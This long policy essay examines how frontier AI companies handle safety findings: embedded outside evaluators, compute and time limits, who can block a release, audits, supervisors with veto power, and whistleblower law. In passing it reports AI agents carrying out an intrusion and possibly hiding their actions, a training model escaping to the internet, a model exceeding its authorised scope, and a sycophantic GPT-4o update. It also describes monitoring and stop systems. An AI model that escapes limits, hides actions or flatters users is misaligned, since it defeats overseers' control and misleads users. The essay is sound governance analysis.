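Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29. The company first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice in August, for six days in all. OpenAI set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had hidden their actions. OpenAI had requested one question, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The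 agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked, and how well OpenAI had investigated. These omitted questions bear most on the company's safety staff, so the report by Wijk and colleagues is good evidence about the agents but weak evidence about what employees knew or could have done.

The investigators could not query the main model, and they had to request records instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI assembled the first dataset, about 285 transcripts, by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search could easily miss agents that had talked to the others without joining the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check this larger collection,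 the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the collection covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. They then substantially revised their report.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information before publication. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to thirty, compared with more than a hundred in the private version of the report. The investigators say the company removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

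Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and praised the nine OpenAI researchers they had interviewed for their openness. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, they acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An internal evaluator who has to work with the same product team on the next model may feel similar pressure.

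Critics have focused on how small the investigation was. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the investigators had six days and so depended on AI agents to read the transcripts, and that Greenblatt found the agents' output often wrong, overconfident or incomplete. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Charnock and colleagues, who favour more such work, also say limited access and capacity constrained the investigation.

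In a second, overlapping exercise from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each had one researcher at OpenAI to test its monitoring of internal agents, with access to code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had deeper access to OpenAI's systems than those in the first exercise but, unlike them, could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

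### Embedded assessments

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, want embedded assessments to become permanent. They propose that evaluators have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. Evaluators should also receive anything else they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it should explain. They would publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

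Charnock and colleagues see five main benefits in having evaluators work inside the company. Evaluators can check for risks that depend on live systems, such as whether a monitor's alerts reach a person who reviews them, which they can't do with only a copy of the model. A company can protect its secrets better when it controls the room and the computers. Evaluators on site can also follow up unexpected findings more easily, help to fix weaknesses before they cause an incident, and investigate faster if one happens, because they already know the systems and have permission to use them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may come across secrets by accident, that their findings may create legal trouble, and that the work takes up employees' time. They think companies can manage these problems, as banks and drug manufacturers do with their own inspectors.

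Equal access gives outsiders nothing, however, if a company locks its own evaluators out of a model. In July, equal access would not have opened the main model to anyone. The standard could still be useful, because a company can't promise equal access without working out what its employees can reach. If it published that information, outsiders would have direct evidence of internal access for the first time.

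OpenAI and Anthropic have promised something close to this standard. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get such access to its offices, internal tools and systems. The Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic told employees to share information with METR, except for certain categories, including model designs.

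OpenAI made its own arrangements more gradually. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company published four priority areas and seven principles for outside assessors that September, including time for it to fix problems before publication. Agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire followed in November, though access differs between assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes common protocols for a secure on-site workplace, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. According to ITPro, the company also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment of safety controls.

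| Assessor | What it may examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Agreed models, periods and questions only |
| METR | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; scope of a second assessment not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, safety documents | About six weeks at first; no public results on internal-only models |
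| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; access described only as "deep" |

Access to staff is the most disputed part. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. OpenAI may also withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so.

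Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Tomek Korbak, one of the three fired researchers, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the evaluators who investigated the July intrusion. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

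How much these limits matter depends on what an evaluator is looking for. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, sample the checkpoints and read the monitoring records, which may be close to what an employee studying that run would use. The limits are a much greater obstacle to finding problems that nobody has yet identified. The warning signs that one OpenAI team saw in May would have been easier to find in workplace messages than in a file of test results, and an approved list of interviewees may leave out the one engineer who noticed something strange. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one purpose of outside assessment, so the company has reason to widen the list of interviewees.

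thezvi welcomes the four agreements but observes that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce may come closest in early 2027, when it hopes to study how test results inform decisions to release a model.

### Computing power and time

A tester with every permission still needs computing power to run the model and enough time to understand the results. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success. The chance rises to 63 percent with 100 attempts and 95 percent with about 300. If each attempt lasts a full day, 300 attempts take most of a year when run one at a time, or a great deal of computing power when run in parallel.

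Running many copies of an AI agent at once saves time, but someone still has to make sense of what they do. Wijk and colleagues used roughly $400,000 worth of model access in six days, and OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) a minute. The researchers still could not check as much of the AI agents' analysis as they wanted.

When OpenAI created its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, according to *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024). Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent.

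The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman reaffirmed the pledge in August 2024. By then the team no longer existed, and he spoke of at least 20 percent for safety measures in general. That promise is much looser, because a company could count the computing power it uses to filter public chats and give little to researchers studying future models. OpenAI's original announcement had also referred to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which became a smaller share of the total as the company grew. Without published accounts, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI kept either version, and an employee whose request is refused can't easily point to a broken rule.

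Testing time has caused similar disputes. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, launched that May, into about a week to meet a date its leaders had already chosen. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside groups only days to test its newest models, after allowing about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

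Both sides may have been right about the facts. Automation shortens a test of a thousand short questions with known answers, but it helps less when an evaluator has to work out why a model did something unexpected. A deadline also affects what the evaluator looks for, since a person with five days will sensibly run the planned tests first and leave unexpected results for later.

By 2026, companies were using models internally well before release, so the deadline that mattered for safety testing came earlier. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applied this strictly, evaluators would no longer have to fit their work into the last weeks before a launch, and an unanswered question could hold up training.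 OpenAI described these as initial guidelines and was still working on a framework to apply them.

Some evidence also suggests that requests for more information can delay a release. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. Many other times, he said, its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows the oversight of OpenAI by its nonprofit parent. Kolter was describing a board committee, however, and an employee who needs another week may have to persuade a manager to ask for it.

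## Reporting lines and the power to stop a model

An evaluator who has shown that a model is dangerous still has to convince someone with the power to block its release. At OpenAI that person is the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's growth. Other companies assign the decision differently, and some have published very little about who makes it.

### Who decides

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the evidence on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or conclude that they fall short and propose additions or restrictions that would make release acceptable. OpenAI wants the group's proposals to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group could still recommend a long delay, but the procedure encourages it to look for a way to release the model.

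The group sends its recommendation to the chief executive or a designee, who decides whether to release the model and whether to accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms that leaders can renew. Leaders may also decide without the group. The framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice.

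An executive who disagrees with the group can usually overrule it without breaking a rule, because the executive also judges whether the safeguards on a High model are sufficient. In the company's records, an override could look like an ordinary decision that they were.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company not to deploy a covered model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Drawing on the advisory group's recommendations, staff must document why they consider the risk acceptable and what might make that judgement wrong. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee the process. Investigators can later check the written reasons, but the company still decides what counts as acceptable, and the framework covers internal use only in some cases.

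The Safety and Security Committee oversees all this for OpenAI's board. When the company created the committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was one of its four members (Fortune, 2024), so the chief executive would have helped oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee. Altman left and Zico Kolter became chair, according to the newsletter Obsolete. The committee can delay a release until the model meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, and it is also responsible for approving the framework that sets those criteria.

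The Preparedness Framework describes a more modest role for the committee, which gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while the board may reverse a decision. Kolter's testimony that the committee twice asked for a delay suggests that it uses its influence. But directors can only question decisions they hear about. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company says these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open who decides whether the group sees them.

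Anthropic has a named official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, rather than a group like OpenAI's. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the officer reported breaches of the policy to the board. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took the post in 2024. Colleagues would find a co-founder hard to ignore, but Kaplan also helps run the company whose models he judges.

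Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of its board, so it could eventually replace directors who ignored safety findings. Replacing directors is a slow remedy for an evaluator who objects to a launch next week, because the trustees do not approve individual models.

Other companies are vaguer about who decides. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework requires an appropriate governance body to approve the general release of a model that has reached a threshold, but does not give any one body sole responsibility. Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to an unnamed leadership team. xAI's 2025 framework assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers without specifying who makes the decision.

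| Company | Who reviews the finding | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (framework of April 2025, rewrite announced August 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board, with its safety committee reviewing | How often leaders reject the group's advice |
| Anthropic (roles as set out in 2025; policy rewritten February 2026) | Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer and the chief executive | Board; the trust can choose most directors | How often a finding has held back a model |
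| Google DeepMind (2025) | Internal safety councils | An "appropriate" governance body | Unclear | Whether anyone can halt a deployment independently of executives |
| Meta (2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | An unnamed leadership team | No stated power for the board | Who sits on the leadership team |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners | Undefined | Unclear | Who has the final say |

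*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

Scores for independent oversight were even lower, with a median of zero for having an executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent, while Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25 percent for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Stelling and colleagues also found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto at most companies.

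The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest for governance as a whole. The median score was 20 percent, and a company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 75 percent. Companies can copy a reporting line from a bank, but there is no settled method yet for measuring some of the risks. However, the scores measure what companies have written down, so a company would score badly if its good process was informal and well if it ignored an excellent policy. The study also predates the 2026 changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

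### When one executive is responsible for research and safety

Since OpenAI's reorganisation of July 2026, Mia Glaese has overseen both the people who build a model and the people who may recommend holding it back.

Such an arrangement can weaken a finding without anyone giving an improper order. A manager worried about a launch date may ask for one more experiment, suggest softer wording, or question whether the problem is serious enough to take further. Each request can be reasonable, but the evaluator knows that the same manager will decide next year's budget and promotions, and may start raising these objections to their own findings before the manager does. OpenAI has not published evidence showing whether this happens there.

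The advisory group offers another route, since its members come from across the company. But OpenAI's leadership appoints them too, so the protection is only partial.

There is a reasonable case for joint control. An executive who runs both research and safety can delay a training run without first persuading another department. A separate safety office may also be easy to ignore. Constantin cautions that people may file warnings with a central team instead of acting on them. In August, when OpenAI was raising its security requirements for training runs, Glaese told reporters that teams would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. A research chief opposed to safety work is unlikely to have said that. However, she said it a few weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, when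 the company's leaders and the public were already paying attention.

Data on banks offer some evidence on whether reporting lines matter. Most large banks had risk managers before the 2008 financial crisis, but the managers' standing varied. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), the economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of that standing for just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. The index included whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

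Banks with higher scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the researchers measured as the average loss on a bank's shares on its worst 5 percent of trading days. Pay can be used to measure independence because it partly reflects rank. A trader is more likely to listen to a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive than to one several levels down.

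Aebi, Sabato and Schmid looked more directly at reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They studied American banks' share returns and profitability in 2007 and 2008, controlling for factors such as board size and the chief executive's shareholding. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better than those where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Most of the usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, had no clear relationship with performance, and some were associated with worse performance.

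Neither study assigned reporting lines at random. A cautious bank might give its risk officer more power and also buy fewer risky mortgages, in which case changing the reporting line at a reckless bank would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this statistically, but no such method can fully separate the effect of a bank's rules from the effect of its culture. Both studies also rely heavily on one crisis and on losses to the banks themselves. An AI company might harm other people without losing money, so its shareholders would have less reason to welcome a powerful risk officer.

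Still, the studies suggest that the reporting line matters. They also suggest what a frontier company could easily disclose: the rank of its most senior safety official, how that person's pay compares with that of product and research heads, and how often that person meets the board without the chief executive.

### Findings that could not block a launch

Direct access to the board helps little if a company's rules don't treat a finding as a reason to delay a release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model flatter users and go along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

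OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like answers that agree with them, and the company thinks using these ratings weakened another part of the training that had limited flattery. Before the launch, results looked good both on the standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users.

Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. They had not specifically identified sycophancy, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company therefore had to weigh the testers' impression against two sets of favourable numbers. It launched the update on April 25, started to reverse it three days later, and afterwards called the launch the wrong decision.

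The testers' warning had reached the people who could act on it, and they could have delayed the launch without breaking any rule. But OpenAI treated certain safety results as reasons to block a launch and had not given a tester's unease the same status, so anyone who wanted a delay would have had to argue that a hunch should outweigh data from real users. OpenAI has not described a formal safety recommendation, so it would be inaccurate to say the launch overrode one.

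OpenAI's published thresholds would not have caught the problem either. The Preparedness Framework it had issued earlier that month tracks only risks that meet five criteria, including that they are measurable and that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Flattery harms people gradually, and OpenAI wasn't measuring it. The new version of the framework also dropped persuasion, leaving it to other policies. Narrow criteria sensibly keep evaluators focused on catastrophes, but staff who notice other problems need another way to delay a launch.

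After the reversal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. This would make it much easier for a tester with misgivings to argue against a launch. Applying the policy also requires judgement, because testers will often dislike something harmless about a new model.

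### Going round the gate

A formal review can't stop a model if a team can deploy it without that review. In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of Bing in India that used an early, unreleased form of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval (Kevin Roose, 2024, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*).

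Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used OpenAI's models. After the article appeared, it confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the safety board had not reviewed them beforehand. It said the board approved the tests later.

Someone at Microsoft may have thought the tests were too small to count as a release. If so, the dispute resembles the one over which changes make a model "new". But a review after the fact weakens the safety board's position, because the board then has to justify taking the model away from users, whereas before a test the people who want to run it must show that it is acceptable.

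OpenAI and Microsoft also shared this approval process. OpenAI's staff could refuse to approve a test, but Microsoft controlled the search engine. The power to stop a model works better when the model cannot run without approval, because a team then cannot run it by forgetting or avoiding the review.

### When a rival's progress changes the answer

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to hold back a model, or stop training more capable ones, if the model crossed a threshold and the company could not put the required safeguards in place. A full rewrite of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published Risk Reports and on Frontier Safety Roadmaps,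 which set out planned safety work.

This changes what an evaluation team can achieve with the same result. Under the old policy, the team had to show that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were missing. Now someone also has to judge how far ahead Anthropic is. Executives have special knowledge of that which evaluators lack, though executives can honestly disagree about a rival's unreleased models.

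The argument for the change is that a company can stop only its own work. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. A pledge that leaders would abandon under pressure may also be worse than a weaker one they intend to keep. But several companies could each decide that they lack a significant lead, and then none of them would pause.

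OpenAI has a related exception under which it may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Those conditions make the exception narrower than a general appeal to competition, and the announcement would let staff and outsiders see that the company had used it. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors can still let standards slip across the industry.

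### Findings that did stop work

Safety findings sometimes do stop expensive work, as they did several times at OpenAI in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before from expert assessments and a few days of test results. Because of this finding, OpenAI extended its strictest monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools, and paused many Astra workloads until staff could move them to more secure systems.

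OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company held back its largest planned training run for longer while it tried smaller ones. It acknowledged that the stricter requirements had caused significant costs and delays.

Another stop followed on September 20, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Training resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests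 the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said the decision was not in response to any safety incident. The delay shows that Anthropic will still slow down voluntarily after dropping its pledge, but it does not show that an evaluator's finding caused the delay.

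The September halt and much of the August pause reveal less about safety staff, because they came after models had escaped their limits, when almost any responsible manager would have acted. Astra's rating and the decision on GPT-6.1 are better evidence, because internal tests led to restrictions before anyone reported outside harm from those models.

OpenAI has presented all of these stops as decisions by the company. It has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended each one, whether Altman made the final choice, or whether anybody argued against it. The stops therefore show that OpenAI's leadership can halt a model and sometimes does, but not whether a safety team could do so against the leadership's wishes. The public record is also biased, because a company has much more reason to announce a pause than to announce that it overruled someone.

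One of the August changes makes it easier for staff to justify a pause. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so they no longer need to prove that something is wrong before stopping it.

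A fast agent can still do damage in an hour. In the autumn OpenAI introduced the Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that the software running a model must get permission from the Control Room before it returns each answer. A monitoring model can trigger a stop, and if the Control Room fails, so does every request. The Control Room is also harder to bypass because research teams don't have to build their own off switches and OpenAI checks for models running outside the system. However, a manager who can restart a stopped task could still overrule the person who stopped it.

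OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company could use the rewrite to settle who may order a stop, who may lift it, and whether that person must give a written reason.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work. They are employees or contractors of the company, but they report directly to its board, not to the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that internal auditors test models, check the systems around them, and examine how people make decisions.

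The last of these is the most relevant to overrides. An auditor could check, for each release in the past year, who recommended what, who decided, and whether the reasons were recorded. In the Indian case, an auditor could have compared the models Microsoft was running with those the safety board had approved. In the sycophancy case, an auditor might have noticed that testers had no recognised way to delay a launch. Neither check requires much knowledge of how to train a model.

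Gomez and colleagues rate this work as cheap and unlikely to disrupt launches. They also expect its results to stay valid for longer than model tests, because decision structures rarely change. But within about two months in the summer of 2026, OpenAI changed the head of its research and safety organisation, disputed reports that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, and started rewriting its main safety policy. An annual audit finished in June would have described arrangements that no longer existed by September.

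Audit frequency is a problem even at a stable company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would come after about three launches. More frequent audits would be more useful but would take more of safety staff's time, because they would have to supply the documents.

Internal auditors also work for the company they audit. Outsourcing audits makes auditors more independent but gives outsiders access to sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. They draw on work by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who warned that real independence may be hard to preserve in fast-moving companies run by their founders.

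Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for internal audit. These companies could improve their auditing, but an auditor reports that a control failed and leaves the board to fix it. Safety staff need someone who can act sooner when a launch is two days away.

### A supervisor with the power to halt

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an independent team inside each frontier company, with the same access as employees and the authority to stop any action on a short, published list. The list might include starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, and letting agents work outside a sandbox. The outside assessors who started work at OpenAI in November 2026 have some of this access but no authority to stop anything.

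An independent body would pay the supervisors from a common fund that the companies contribute to, so no company could punish an unwelcome decision by cutting off a supervisor's salary. A supervisor with a concern would take it first to a named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop a model would not report to the chief executive.

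This would address the reporting line more fully than internal audit does. It would help less with a finding like the testers' unease about GPT-4o, unless the agreed list covered it. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that companies might write the list so that it never applies. They also expect supervisors to depend on the company for technical explanations, and many people qualified to supervise will have worked at a frontier company or will hope to work at one.

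The arrangement would start as a contract, and a company might withdraw rather than accept a stop that could waste years of work. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that insurers, customers and suppliers of computing power make supervision a condition of doing business, and that the strongest powers take effect only once enough companies have signed. They think lasting supervision will eventually need a law. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. No frontier company has tried the proposal.

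Even a legal power can go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial supervisor, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a frontier training run would face similar pressure not to act, because stopping it causes an immediate, visible loss while the disaster it would prevent remains hypothetical.

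A supervisor with a veto may instead use it too often. They may not know that engineers have already fixed a fault, or that an alarming log entry came from a deliberate test. Supervisors also get more blame for approving a model that causes harm than for delaying one that would have been fine, so caution is safer for their careers.

Rare dangers make this worse. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed releases are seriously dangerous, and that a supervisor stops nine of those but also stops 10 percent of the safe ones. The supervisor would halt 108 releases, 99 of them safe. Preventing nine disasters could easily justify 99 needless delays. But the staff would mostly experience the delays, and after a few years many of them would probably want a new supervisor.

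Some delays also reduce safety. OpenAI's restrictions in August affected safety research along with everything else, and the company had to prioritise that research in the move to more secure systems. OpenAI also expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so a halt could deprive defenders of a tool they need.

Anyone who uses a veto also has to explain why. OpenAI's board had full authority to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and did so with only a brief public explanation. The directors may have had good reasons, but most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

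These objections are strongest against a long or indefinite veto. If a safety employee can halt a run for a day, a false alarm delays the run by a day, and people with more context have time to examine the alarm. Extending the halt should require more evidence and the agreement of someone outside the research organisation. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for their supervisor. An emergency stop would lapse quickly unless the independent body extended it, the company could appeal without a long wait, and every override would be published with its reason.

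## Taking a concern past management

An evaluator whose manager declines to act can still use an internal hotline, write to the board, report to a government authority, talk to a journalist or resign. A report to the hotline or the board can reach someone with the power to hold back a model. Regulators and journalists can rarely stop a launch within days, and an employee who goes to them may be breaking a contract.

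### Confidentiality, equity and the 2024 letter

AI companies require staff to keep non-public information confidential, for much the same security and privacy reasons they restrict access to models. But this confidentiality usually covers safety findings too, including test scores and planned launch dates. Non-disparagement agreements go further and forbid people to criticise the company even when they rely only on public facts.

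OpenAI used to tie non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, the stake in the company that an employee has already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong agreement in 2024, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity. After Vox made the terms public that May, Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not do so, released them from the agreements unless the promise was mutual, and removed the terms from its standard exit papers. Former employees still had a duty of confidentiality, so they could now criticize the company but could not publish the test results behind their criticism.

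In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not illegal. The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

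1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. To give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

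Companies understandably object to letting staff publish confidential information, since an employee could misjudge the danger and help an attacker or a competitor. But unless companies commit to allowing this, an employee whose finding everyone else has ignored can warn the public only in general terms.

### Hotlines and the board

California has since required the largest companies to provide an anonymous channel. The law, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

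AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the company to send monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, describing its investigation and any action it has taken. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share them with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing.

This timetable suits an ongoing problem, such as a monitoring system whose alerts nobody reads, but it is too slow for a concern about a launch next week. A report that arrives just after a quarterly summary could take almost three months to reach the directors, unless whoever runs the channel passes it on sooner.

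Anonymity may not last either. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that companies can probably work out who sent an internal report, and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying. If four people ran a test, anyone who describes it in detail is probably one of those four. A vaguer report would hide its author better but give investigators less to check.

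LawAI also points out that SB 53 lets an employee use the anonymous channel in good faith, but forbids retaliation only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the report revealed a violation or a serious danger. Someone who reports a sincere hunch, and whose name then leaks, might have no claim under the law.

An employee in a hurry can write directly to a director, who, if persuaded, can question the launch before it happens. SB 53 protects reports to "a person with authority over the covered employee", which probably includes directors, although the text doesn't mention them there. The employee would give up anonymity and bypass a manager they may have to work with for years.

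Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell which account is right.

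SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win in the cases it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The employee can also ask a court for a quick order against the retaliation, though this order would not stop the company from releasing the model.

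### Reporting to a government

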